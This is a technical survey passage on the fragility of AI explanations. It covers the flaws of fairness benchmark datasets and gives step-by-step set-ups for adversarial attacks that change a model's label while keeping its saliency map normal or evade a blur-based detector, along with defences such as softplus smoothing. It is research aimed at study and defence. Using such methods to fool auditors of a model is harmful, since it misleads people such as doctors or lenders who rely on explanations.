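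The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the data from records in Broward County, Florida, to audit the tool for racial bias. The features are mainly age, criminal history and the current charge. Researchers choose which columns to use. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), for example, reduces the data to 6,150 rows and 7 columns. Case studies usually test whether a model that relies on race can pass an inspection.

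In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) counted how often each dataset appeared across more than 500 articles on fairness published between 2014 and 2021. Adult appeared 118 times, COMPAS 81, German Credit 35 and Communities and Crime 26. More than 100 other datasets appeared only once.

Research on attacks is just as concentrated. Baniecki and Biecek count ImageNet in 8 of the 11 image studies that attack explanations, though their table of attacks lists 14 such studies, 9 of which use ImageNet. COMPAS appears in five of the six tabular studies they list as attacks on fairness measures. The survey also matches five defences to a well-known attack on LIME and SHAP that they might stop. Three of the five used the same datasets as the attack (credit, COMPAS, and Communities and Crime). Success on those datasets is weak evidence that a defence would work on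 unfamiliar tabular data.

### Setting up an image attack

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a saliency map reveals what an attack exploited, and chooses CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget and projected gradient descent (PGD). A full set-up looks like this:

1. **Images.** Run the 10,000 test images through the model and keep those it classifies correctly, since an image that was already wrong can't show what the attack did. If that leaves too many to explain, draw a random sample before running the attack.
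2. **Pixel scale.** Divide the stored values, which run from 0 to 255, by 255.
3. **Budget.** Allow each colour value to change by at most 8/255, and keep it between 0 and 1.
4. **Steps.** Take 20 steps of 2/255. From a random start, a value may have to cross the whole permitted range of 16/255, which takes 8 steps. The other 12 give the attack room to change direction.
5. **Random starts.** Run the attack from 10 random points within the budget. It succeeds on an image if any run changes the label.
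6. **Rounding.** Round the result to whole grey levels, save it as an ordinary image file, load it again and check that the label is still wrong.
7. **Explanation.** Compute the saliency map for the original label on the original image. On the altered image, compute one map for the original label and another for the new label, with the same settings.

Applying an attack's budget on the wrong pixel scale can make a model look much more robust than it is. Many networks first subtract the average from each colour channel and divide by the channel's standard deviation, which is about 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the researcher applies a budget of 8/255 after that division, the real change is only about 2 grey levels instead of 8. The simplest fix is to treat the normalisation as the network's first layer and attack the raw pixels.

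The class each map explains in step 7 matters because maps for "dog" and "cat" can differ on the same unaltered photograph. If the researcher compares the dog map of the original with the cat map of the altered image, part of the difference comes from the change of class. It also helps to compare the attack with random noise of the same size. Some explanations shift whenever any pixels change, so only a shift larger than the one noise causes can be evidence of the attack's effect.

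An attack on the explanation needs a different stopping rule. Baniecki and Biecek describe an attacker who uses the same kind of small steps and the same budget but follows the gradient of the explanation, and the altered image must keep its original label.

Success rates are easy to confuse with robust accuracy. If the model classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 images correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 4,500 of those, the attack's success rate is 50% (4,500 of 9,000) and the model's robust accuracy is 45% (4,500 of 10,000). A paper therefore has to state which figure it reports.

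For anyone to repeat the test, the researcher has to report the model, its accuracy on normal images, how many images were attacked and how they were chosen, and every setting in steps 2 to 6. The report should also give the loss function, whether the attacker could use gradients, and results for several budgets. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows. If a model still scores well at a budget of 0.5, which lets the attacker erase the image, the attack isn't working properly. If running ten times as many steps lowers accuracy much further, the original attack was too weak.

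### Setting up an attack on a row of Adult

The Adult dataset comes from a census survey, in which nobody is applying for anything, so the researcher has to invent an attacker. For example, a lender might approve applicants whose predicted income is above $50,000. The attacker could be a 37-year-old woman with a clerical job, a bachelor's degree and a 40-hour week. The model places her below that threshold, and she is willing to lie on the form. The lender checks her identity documents and degree certificate but does not verify her job.

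The usual first step is to scale each numerical field so that its smallest value in the data becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. Applying the image budget of 8/255 to her row then gives the following:

| Field | Her value | What 8/255 permits | A rule that fits the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 37 | 34.7 to 39.3 | Fixed |
| Education code (1 to 16) | 13 | 12.5 to 13.5 | Fixed, along with the degree |
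| Hours per week | 40 | 36.9 to 43.1 | Whole numbers from 35 to 45 |
| Capital gain | $0 | Up to $3,137 | Fixed |
| Occupation | Clerical | 97% clerical, 3% sales | Any one of 14 occupations |
| Sex | Female | 97% female, 3% male | Fixed |

The L∞ budget allows changes a person could not make but rules out obvious lies, most clearly a false job. Software normally turns a category such as occupation into a set of columns, with a 1 in the column for the person's job and a 0 in all the others. Changing the job means changing one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which is an L∞ distance of 1. No single budget works for both categories and numeric fields such as age, because a budget below one half cannot change any category once the values are rounded back, and a budget of 1 can change every category but can also turn a 17-year-old into a 90-year-old.

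The Census Bureau capped capital gain at $99,999 to protect people's identities, as Fabris and colleagues explain. This cap sets the top of the scale, and therefore the $3,137 that the attacker may add.

Fields also depend on one another. Adult records education twice, as a category and as a number, so changing only one of them produces a contradiction. A man cannot have the relationship status "wife", so a test that changes only the sex column in a wife's row creates an impossible record. Someone whose employer field reads "never worked" can't have a 40-hour week. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) distinguishes the requirement that an altered row be consistent, meaning that it could occur in the real world, from the requirement that the attack leave alone any field the attacker cannot modify.

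Fabris and colleagues could not establish the precise meaning of a column called "fnlwgt", so dropping it or holding it fixed is safest. About 7% of the rows have missing values. If the researcher keeps "missing" as a category, the applicant can also leave the occupation box blank.

Under these rules, there are few enough possible forms to run the attack without gradients. The applicant can choose from 6 kinds of paid employer, 14 occupations and 11 values for her hours, which makes 924 forms, including the honest one. The researcher can run all of them through the model, then discard any that don't resemble a real person in the data. Unlike PGD on an image, this search is exhaustive. If no form changes the decision, the model is robust for this applicant under these rules, and no stronger attack could change that result.

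The report should list the fields the attacker may change, the values each may take, the rules linking the fields, and how plausibility is tested. It should also state how many altered rows broke a rule and whether those rows counted as failures.

### Image methods on tables, and what replaced them

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, tried to define a "small" change to a loan application by what the person checking it would notice. A loan officer will look closely at income but may not care how many pets the applicant has, so a large change to the number of pets is less likely to be noticed than a small change to income.

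They put this into a formula. If r is the list of changes and v is a list of weights for how closely an expert would check each feature, the perceptibility of the attack is the norm of r after multiplying each change by its weight. The attack, LowProFool, uses gradient descent to minimise

L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖,

where L is small when the model gives the decision t that the applicant wants, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and λ controls how strongly the attack avoids closely checked features. After each step, the attack moves any value outside a feature's observed range back to the limit.

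On German Credit, LowProFool changed the model's decision for 94% of applicants. DeepFool, an image attack that searches for the smallest change that produces a different label, succeeded for all of them. LowProFool's changes were larger on average, with an L2 norm of 0.34 against 0.21, but after weighting they were about half as large as DeepFool's.

The fast gradient sign method succeeded on only 19% of German Credit applicants, 59% of customers in a dataset of credit card defaults, and nobody in two other credit datasets. Its successful changes on German Credit averaged about 40 times the distance between an applicant and the most similar other applicant. An auditor who ran only this attack might have called some of the models robust, even though DeepFool changed nearly every decision.

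Although the paper's title calls the attacks "imperceptible", Ballet and colleagues did not show the altered applications to loan officers. They estimated how much attention experts pay to each feature from its correlation with the label. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) points out that nobody had tested this measure or its rivals against human judgement, and uses the L2 norm instead. On the Australian Credit dataset, LowProFool's weighted changes were about four times as large as the distance from the original applicant to the nearest other real applicant.

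LowProFool also avoids most of the difficulties in the Adult example because Ballet and colleagues dropped unordered categories such as occupation and treated whole-number fields as continuous. But keeping each value within its usual range does not prevent impossible combinations of values.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) built a benchmark, *TabularBench*, around those combinations. They looked for real, public datasets with two classes and explicit relationships between features, and found only five: botnet traffic, loan applications, malware, phishing websites and survival in intensive care. None of the four standard fairness tables is among them. The loan data has 28 features and 9 non-linear rules. A typical rule for loan data is that the monthly instalment must match the loan's size, interest rate and length. If an altered row breaks a rule, the system rejects it and the attack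 fails.

The attack combines two searches. One resembles PGD but adds a penalty for broken rules and repairs the row during the search. The other is a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates a collection of altered rows and favours those that come closer to fooling the model with small changes and no broken rules. It needs no gradient, so it can handle rules that a gradient-based search can't.

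Five neural networks with ordinary training scored between 66% and 70% on the unaltered loan data. Under attack, one kept 53.6% accuracy and the other four fell below 8%, so accuracy on unaltered data did not predict how well a network would withstand the attack. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of one network, TabTransformer, from 7.9% to 70.3% under attack and from 69.5% to 73.9% on unaltered data. By contrast, robust models for CIFAR-10 usually lose accuracy on unaltered images.

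Simonetto and colleagues also compared attacks that obey the rules with attacks that ignore them. Among models with ordinary training, resistance to one kind of attack was unrelated to resistance to the other. A tabular robustness score from an attack that ignores the rules therefore can't show which model is safer in practice.

Lenders often add features that applicants never see, such as a ratio calculated from two answers on the form. An attacker who changes an answer also changes the ratio, perhaps without knowing it. Someone filling in a form therefore can't set every input directly, unlike the white-box attacker in most image studies.

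### Coding errors in German Credit

The original documentation of German Credit gives the wrong meaning for several codes. The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the errors in 2019, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) is a corrected version of the data.

The most serious error for fairness research concerns sex. The dataset combines sex and marital status in one column, and the same code covers single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover the borrower's sex from the column. Fabris and colleagues found many papers that still used it as a protected attribute years after the correction. The old documentation also reverses the two values of another column, which makes fewer than 5% of a German bank's borrowers appear to be German.

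These mistakes affect explanations but not a model's accuracy, since the numbers in the table stay the same. An attribution can correctly identify a column as important while the accompanying text gives the opposite of the column's meaning.

How much this problem matters depends on the claim. If a researcher builds a model that deliberately uses the "sex" column and then hides this from an auditor, the demonstration still works, because the model uses the column regardless of what it measures. But the data can't support a finding that lenders treated women worse. Fabris and colleagues advise readers to treat experiments that extract sex from the dataset as "noisy at best".

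The loans in the sample date from 1973 to 1975, and the bank had approved all of them, so there is no information about people it turned away. Bad loans make up 300 of the 1,000 rows because the original researchers deliberately oversampled them. The loan amounts have undergone an unknown mathematical transformation, so if an attack changes the amount by a tenth of its range, we can't tell how much money that represents.

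### The income threshold in Adult

In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues objected to the $50,000 cut-off. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and only about 24% of people earned more than $50,000. The share was about 12% among Black people and 11% among women.

A model could therefore predict "no" for every woman and be right about 89% of the time. Ding and colleagues trained a simple classifier that was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. The higher accuracy for these two disadvantaged groups mostly reflects how few of their members passed the threshold, but someone who checked only accuracy might think the model served them best.

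To test how much the threshold mattered, they reconstructed the dataset from the original census records, which contain exact incomes, and moved the cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000. The size of the fairness gaps changed substantially. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Researchers who use only the standard version could therefore conclude that fairness requires little loss of accuracy, when that result depends on the $50,000 cut-off chosen in the 1990s.

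Ding and colleagues' replacement, ACSIncome, uses a larger US census survey. The 2018 version has 1,664,500 rows and 10 features, and researchers can select the year, state and income threshold. Ding and colleagues found that fairness gaps varied greatly between states, and that a model trained in one state could become more or less fair when tested in another. Tests on a single national table do not show this variation.

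Two studies can both use the replacement data while predicting quite different things, so a report has to state the year, state, threshold and filters. *Smallset Timelines* (2022), for example, used the same software to prepare 2015 income data for three states, where the median ranged from $31,100 in Utah to $45,000 in Connecticut. More recent work does use ACSIncome. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025), for instance, applies the original $50,000 threshold to the 2018 data for California.

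### Labels and context in COMPAS

A label in COMPAS records whether the police arrested someone again, not whether the person committed another crime. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that the resulting error in the labels is probably larger for some racial groups than for others, because policing varies from place to place. The features have the same weakness, since a record of past arrests partly reflects how heavily the police patrolled a person's neighbourhood. A model can therefore have equal error rates across racial groups when measured against these labels but unequal ones in reality, and there is no reliable record of actual offences to check against.

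ProPublica's processing added another error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the two-year file drops people with less than two years of data unless they were rearrested. Suppose 100 people have two full years of data, and police rearrested 40 of them. Another 50 people have less than two years of data, and police have already rearrested 15 of them. The file keeps those 15 and drops the other 35, so the rearrest rate comes out as 55 in 115, or 48%, instead of 40%.

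A model trained on this data also differs from the COMPAS tool. Fabris and colleagues note that, according to the tool's maker, ProPublica's data lacks several of the risk factors the tool uses. An explanation of a researcher's model is therefore no evidence about how COMPAS works.

Bao and colleagues' main concern is the context in which COMPAS scores are used. A court's decision depends on judges, who may ignore the score, and on local rules about what counts as high risk. They report that some papers treated a high-risk prediction as the favourable outcome only because the dataset codes it as 1. They advise researchers to stop using COMPAS as a general test of fairness methods and recommend well-designed simulations when a paper only needs an example.

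*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) trained many models on COMPAS and found that each group's error rates differed radically from model to model. When it combined the models, the gap in false positive rates between groups shrank to between 1.8% and 3%, much less than most papers report. A fairness gap in one trained model may therefore be partly due to chance. Anyone who claims that an attack widened or hid such a gap needs to show that the change is larger than the differences between ordinary training runs.

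### The case for keeping them

Shared datasets make results comparable. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts Bao and colleagues' criticisms of COMPAS but still uses the dataset, because its method improves on one that earlier researchers had tested on the same data. It presents the result purely as a technical comparison. Fabris and colleagues add that the popular tabular datasets record real human processes, include protected attributes and have different outcome rates across groups. Using them also reassures readers that the researchers did not invent data to suit their algorithm.

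These datasets are better suited to testing attacks than to studying society. One model and one table on which the attack works are enough to show that an attacker can fool an explanation method, even if the labels are badly measured. Claims about how often such attacks succeed, or whether a defence would protect a real lender, need newer and more varied data. Simulated data have the further advantage that the researcher knows exactly how the outcomes arose and can set the amount of bias in advance.

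## From 2017: input changes that alter the explanation

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made small changes to images to alter the saliency map while keeping the predicted label the same. Other researchers soon changed the label while keeping the map the same. This second attack is the more serious problem for anyone who hopes to spot a manipulated input by looking at its explanation.

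### The attack on saliency maps

Let I(x) be the saliency map for an image x. Ghorbani and colleagues take the absolute value of every pixel's score and divide it by the total, so the scores in a map always add up to 1. Scaling the whole map up or down then makes no difference, and the attacker has to move importance from some pixels to others. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged label,

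where D measures how much two maps differ. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of D:

- The top-k attack lowers the combined score of the k pixels that ranked highest on the original image.
- The centre-of-mass attack averages the positions of all pixels, weighted by their scores, and moves that average as far as possible from where it started.
- The targeted attack raises the combined score of a region that the attacker has picked, such as a patch of sky.

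The search works like projected gradient descent (PGD), with D in place of the loss and 300 steps of half a grey level each. The attacker then keeps the image from any step that has the largest D and still has the original label.

The ReLU function, which most image networks use, makes the attack difficult to compute. ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network consists of many linear pieces, and the gradient is constant within each piece. An attacker needs to know how the gradient map responds to a change in the pixels, but the calculated response is zero almost everywhere. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, while they computed the attack. They then tested the finished image on the original network.

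### Results on ImageNet

Ghorbani and colleagues ran the attack on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, had labelled correctly. They produced the explanation maps with simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit back through the network by comparing each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. They compared two maps by calculating the rank correlation of their pixels and counting how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels appeared in both.

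The attack changed the maps from all three methods, though integrated gradients was the most resistant. The top-k and centre-of-mass versions were about equally effective on both measures, but the centre-of-mass version changed the maps' appearance more. In one targeted example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck while the highlighted area moved to a cloud above it. The targeted version has no average results because someone has to choose a suitable region in each image.

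Even random noise, which isn't designed to affect the explanation, changed it substantially. When Ghorbani and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel's value at random by 8 grey levels out of 255, the maps before and after shared less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels on average.

That figure makes the maps look less stable than they are. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a map of 224 by 224 would share only about 2%, so the overlap was well above chance. A bright spot that moves one pixel to the side also counts as a complete loss. According to the paper's appendix, noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mostly disturbed local detail. Noise is therefore enough to undermine a claim about particular pixels, but moving the highlighted area to a different object took a deliberate attack.

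### Roses and sunflowers

Some explanations point to training examples instead of pixels. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image z would change if one training image zᵢ counted slightly more in training:

I(zᵢ, z) = −∇θL(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇θL(zᵢ).

Here θ is the model parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula compares how the two images would change the parameters, with H⁻¹ adjusting for the curvature of the loss. Only the factor ∇θL(z) depends on the test image, so a single step like that of the fast gradient sign method is enough for an attack.

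Ghorbani and colleagues took a network pre-trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on 1,000 photographs of roses and sunflowers, reaching 97.5% accuracy on validation images. They then altered each of 200 test images to reduce the influence of its three most influential training images. When pixels could change by up to 8 grey levels, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of about 10 grey levels lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8.

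In one case the network became more confident that a sunflower was a sunflower, while the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses. A person shown those roses as the reason for the prediction would have good reason to think the network was mixing up the two flowers.

### Why the map can move while the output stays put

Ghorbani and colleagues blamed non-linearity and the large number of pixels. If the score is linear, w·x, its gradient is w for every input and no attack can change the map. They therefore analysed the simplest non-linear model, a single unit S = g(w·x), where g is a smooth curve. The gradient for feature i is wᵢg′(w·x). A small change δ alters this gradient, relative to its original size, by approximately

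(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

If the attacker sets δ = ε·sign(w), then w·δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, so they concluded that explanations of high-dimensional inputs are fragile.

However, the expression depends on the weights only through w·δ and w·x, which are the same for every feature. If one feature's gradient grows by 20%, they all do. Dividing each gradient's magnitude by the total then gives |wᵢ| / Σ|wⱼ| for any input, so the normalised map doesn't change. The rank correlation stays at 1 and the top 1,000 pixels stay the same, so the attack that the one-unit model is meant to explain doesn't work on it.

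A ReLU network can compute the larger of two inputs, f = max(x₁, x₂), as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (0.51, 0.50), the output is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), because small changes to x₁ affect the output and small changes to x₂ don't. At (0.50, 0.51), the output is still 0.51 but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input by 0.01 has shifted all the importance from x₁ to x₂.

Deep networks contain many switches like this. The number of pixels does matter here, because having more of them makes the switches easier for an attacker to flip. As in the linear example behind the fast gradient sign method, many tiny changes that push in the same direction add up, and together they can turn a hidden unit on or off.

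The paper's appendix comes closer to this account with a two-layer network. If the hidden units have perpendicular weight vectors, the input change that alters the gradient most lies along the weights of a single unit, while the gradient combines the weights of many units. An attacker can therefore change the map without following the direction that changes the score fastest.

Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the attack worked less well on CIFAR-10 images than on the much larger ImageNet ones. This fits the argument about dimension, but they used a different network for each dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image size.

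### Copying any map onto any image

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that they could make an image's explanation resemble almost any picture they chose, going further than moving the highlighted area. Their best-known example is a heatmap containing the words "this explanation was manipulated".

Their attacker starts with an image x and a target map hᵗ, then uses gradient descent to minimise

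‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation and g is the network's full list of outputs. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target. The second keeps the outputs for every class close to their original values, which is a stricter condition than keeping the top label. A user who checks the network's confidence as well as its answer would notice very little.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, a widely used classifier, using 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each method. The methods included simple gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score back through the layers. The researchers altered each image to make its explanation match that of another random image, so a photograph of a dog might receive the heatmap of a cat. The manipulated maps closely resembled their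 targets, every label stayed the same, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. Three other architectures gave comparable results.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attack geometrically. The inputs for which the network gives the winning class the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves the input along this surface keeps the output constant, while the gradient turns as sharply as the surface bends. For the maximum of two inputs, the "surface" at output 0.51 is a line with a right-angled corner at (0.51, 0.51), and the two points in the example lie on either side of that corner.

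Sarpong and Commey restate the idea in terms of a ReLU network's linear pieces. The output is continuous where the pieces meet, but the gradient jumps from one constant value to another. They add that the change in the map can be "arbitrarily large", which can't be true of a normalised map because its scores add up to 1.

### Smoothing the explanation with softplus

Rounding off the corners limits how quickly the gradient can turn. The softplus function is

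softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)),

where β controls its sharpness. A large β gives a curve almost identical to ReLU, and a small β gives a gentle bend. For a softplus network whose gradient never becomes too small, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λmax| d(p, p₀) ≤ βC d(p, p₀).

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and p₀ are two nearby inputs with the same output, and d is the distance between them along the surface. λmax is the surface's greatest curvature, and C depends on the network's weights. Halving β halves the bound on how far the gradient can turn. As β grows and softplus approaches ReLU, the bound goes to infinity and no longer constrains the gradient.

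The distance along the surface can also be much greater than the straight-line distance. Two images that look almost identical may therefore be far apart along the surface and have very different explanations.

The defence is to compute the explanation on a softplus copy of the network and leave the original to make the predictions. In the example, the smoothed gradient is (s, 1 − s), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−β(x₁ − x₂))):

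| Sharpness | At (0.51, 0.50) | At (0.50, 0.51) | At (0.90, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no smoothing | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| β = 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) | (1.000, 0.000) |
| β = 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | (1.000, 0.000) |
| β = 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | (0.690, 0.310) |

At β = 10, the attack that reversed the original explanation barely changes the smoothed one, and the explanation at (0.90, 0.10) is still almost exactly right. At β = 1, the smoothing is too strong and gives 31% of the credit at (0.90, 0.10) to an input that would have to rise by 0.8 before it affected the output. Dombrowski and colleagues found that values around 1 worked well for their image networks, but the right value depends on the scale of the numbers inside the network.

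In their experiments, lowering the softplus parameter β recovered the original explanations from manipulated images for all six methods. SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages the explanations of many noisy copies of an image, had a similar effect. They proved that the two approaches are equivalent for a one-layer network if the noise has a particular distribution. The softplus approach takes less computation because it computes one explanation per image, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 noisy copies.

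They also attacked the smoothed explanations directly, which is the fairer test of a defence. The resulting maps resembled their targets less than before, even though the changes to the images were generally as large or larger. This is good evidence that smoothing hinders an attacker who needs one particular map. It is easier to only spoil the explanation, and these tests don't measure how well smoothing prevents that.

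The mathematical bound is also inconclusive, because its value depends on C. Ghorbani and colleagues derived a related limit from the sizes of each layer's weights and warned that such limits are rarely tight in practice. They suggested using it to train networks with steadier gradients, which is one of the training-time defences discussed in the next section.

### Attacks with less access and on newer models

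The attack by Dombrowski and colleagues needs the network's gradients. *eXIAA* instead takes an image from the class the network ranks second and uses that image's explanation to decide what to add to the original. The paper reports that this altered saliency maps, integrated gradients and SHAP-based explanations for two ImageNet architectures, while the changes to the images were invisible to people and had no significant effect on the prediction.

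Targeted manipulation also works on CLIP, the vision-language model. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* describes an attacker with partial knowledge of the system who steers its explanation maps while preserving its predictions. The paper presents this as the first systematic demonstration on CLIP, since earlier security research on the model had focused on predictions. These results suggest that the problem is not limited to the image classifiers of 2017.

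### Changing the label and keeping the explanation

Some researchers had proposed using explanations to detect adversarial examples. An attack that changes the label often scrambles the heatmap too, so a strange heatmap might reveal the attack. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018, presented at a security conference in 2020), Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker can change the label while keeping the heatmap normal.

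Their attack, ADV², minimises

loss(f(x′), t) + λ‖g(x′) − m‖², subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier, g is the explanation method, t is the wrong label the attacker wants and m is the map the attacker wants to show. To hide the attack, m is the map of the original image. The attacker has white-box access to both the classifier and the explanation method.

Zhang and colleagues attacked four quite different methods:

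- Simple gradients.
- CAM, which combines the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer according to how much each contributes to the class.
- RTS, a second neural network trained to predict the heatmap directly.
- MASK, which searches for a small area whose replacement with noise sharply lowers the class score.

Minimising the two terms together from the start was often inefficient. Running several hundred steps of an ordinary attack on the label before adding the explanation term worked better. MASK needed a further adjustment because it runs a search to produce each map. The attacker alternates between updating an estimate of the map and updating the image, and periodically replaces the estimate with a map from MASK.

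ADV² and PGD were tested on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each of two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target for each image. PGD, which only had to change the label, succeeded on all of them. ADV², which also had to keep the explanation, succeeded on 96% to 100%, depending on the network and the explanation method. Keeping the explanation therefore lowered the success rate by at most four percentage points.

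To compare heatmaps, Zhang and colleagues marked the highlighted area in each and divided the overlap by the combined area, so identical areas score 1. On ResNet-50, PGD's images scored 0.21 with MASK and 0.29 with RTS, while the ADV² images scored 0.65 and 0.93. ADV²'s advantage over PGD was smallest with simple gradients.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on a competition-winning classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. The overlap between the manipulated and original heatmaps exceeded 0.62 for all four explanation methods, and the researchers could not tell them apart by eye. A doctor who accepted a diagnosis because the heatmap highlighted the lesion would see no sign of the attack.

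A detector that doesn't use explanations did much better at first. It blurs each image slightly and flags it if the prediction changes. With one setting, it caught about 97% of the PGD images and 99% of the ADV² images. Zhang and colleagues then added a term to the attack that rewarded the same prediction before and after blurring. Detection fell to 16.5% for attacks on MASK and 3.4% for attacks on RTS, and the heatmaps still matched the originals about as well as before.

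### Why an unchanged map is weak evidence

Zhang and colleagues attribute their attack's success to a gap between the classifier and the explanation method. The explanation captures only part of what determines the prediction, so an attacker can control both the prediction and the explanation. To test this, they chose a random wrong label and a random target map for each image, and concluded that an attacker could set the label and the map independently.

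The earlier linear classifier shows the problem with gradient maps more simply. The attacker moved its score from 2 to −1.92, which changed the label, but the gradient was w both before and after. The label depends on the score's value while the map shows its slope, so an ordinary attack, with no attempt to manipulate the explanation, changed the label and left the map exactly as it was.

One possible defence is to compare several explanation methods. Zhang and colleagues found that an image built to fool one type of method often failed to fool another. But the methods often disagree on untouched inputs too, and an attacker who knows which methods the auditor uses could add all of them to the loss function. Zhang and colleagues also proposed training explanation methods on attacked images, which is again a training-time defence.

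### The 2026 study of time series

Monitoring systems in hospitals and factories classify sequences of measurements, and their explanations highlight the part of the signal that mattered. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the reverse attack to such systems in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*. They aimed to make the classifier output a chosen wrong label while the explanation still highlighted the evidence for the correct one.

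Ordinary attacks are poorly suited to this because they change nearly every measurement slightly. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, such attacks make the total importance outside the relevant stretch grow in proportion to the number of measurements there. As a result, the explanation spreads across the whole signal and looks suspicious.

Their attack, TSEF, avoids this in two stages. It first finds a few connected stretches of the signal that affect both the prediction and the explanation. It then strengthens or weakens particular frequencies within those stretches, which alters trends and rhythms instead of adding scattered noise. No measurement may change by more than a tenth of the signal's range, which is about three times the usual limit for images, 8/255 of the pixel range.

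The table compares TSEF with other input changes on two of the study's six datasets, the synthetic LowVar and a set of electrocardiograms (ECGs). The explanations come from TimeX++, a method designed for time series. The match score is 1 if every measurement in the annotated region ranks above every measurement outside it.

| Change to the signal | LowVar: chosen label reached | LowVar: match | ECG: chosen label reached | ECG: match |
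|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.4% | 0.786 | 9.3% | 0.636 |
| PGD | 84.6% | 0.258 | 94.6% | 0.639 |
| ADV², adapted | 79.5% | 0.617 | 93.5% | 0.705 |
| TSEF | 84.8% | 0.845 | 95.1% | 0.713 |

On LowVar, PGD changes the label but ruins the explanation, so an auditor might notice. TSEF changes the label just as often, and explanations of the signals it alters match the correct evidence better than explanations of signals with harmless random noise.

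The ECG results are worse for the auditor, although TSEF's advantage there is small. PGD is an ordinary attack that makes no attempt to preserve the explanation, yet explanations for the signals it altered matched the annotated region about as well as those for signals with random noise. The auditor would have had little warning of the attack from the match score.

The study's results are weaker on a dataset of brain recordings from epilepsy research. Every attack produced its target label less than 21% of the time, so the well-preserved explanations mostly come from failed attacks. TSEF also needs the gradients of both the classifier and the explanation method, so it doesn't directly apply to methods such as LIME.

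Wang and colleagues conclude that "explanation stability is a misleading proxy for decision robustness". The evidence supports this for the white-box attackers they studied. It is still largely unknown whether an outsider with only query access could do the same.

### Whether the network or the explanation method is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues think their attack reveals fragility in the network rather than a fault in the explanation methods. A gradient map measures how the output responds to tiny changes at one input, and it does this correctly for both the original image and the altered one. The maps differ because the network responds differently to tiny changes in each image.

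In *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research*, Chang and Lipson (2019) list the robustness of saliency maps as a myth. They give the example of a network that identifies a spot on an MRI scan as a cancerous tumour, and argue that nobody should trust such results if they rest on fragile interpretation methods.

The two positions address different questions. In the example of the maximum, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both correctly describe what a tiny change would do. But if someone asks which input was responsible for an output of 0.51, the right answer is that the two were almost equally important, and neither gradient shows that. A doctor reading a heatmap is usually asking this broader question, so a map can be mathematically correct and still be unusable for the reader's purpose.

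Nor is it quite right to put all the blame on the network, since other methods behave differently on the same function. Suppose absent inputs count as zero. SHAP gives (0.26, 0.25) at the first point and (0.25, 0.26) at the second, so its explanation hardly moves. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives (0.51, 0) and then (0, 0.51), a complete reversal, because the same input stays ahead all the way along the path from the baseline. The function is identical in every case, so the instability comes from the combination of function and method. (SHAP has a different weakness, which model owners can exploit by altering the model.)

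Dombrowski and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They blame the network's geometry, yet their remedy changes only the explanation. The drawback is that the smoothed map describes a smoothed copy of the network. An engineer investigating why a network fails on one exact input may prefer the unsmoothed gradient, but a doctor choosing where to take a biopsy would be better off with the smoothed map.

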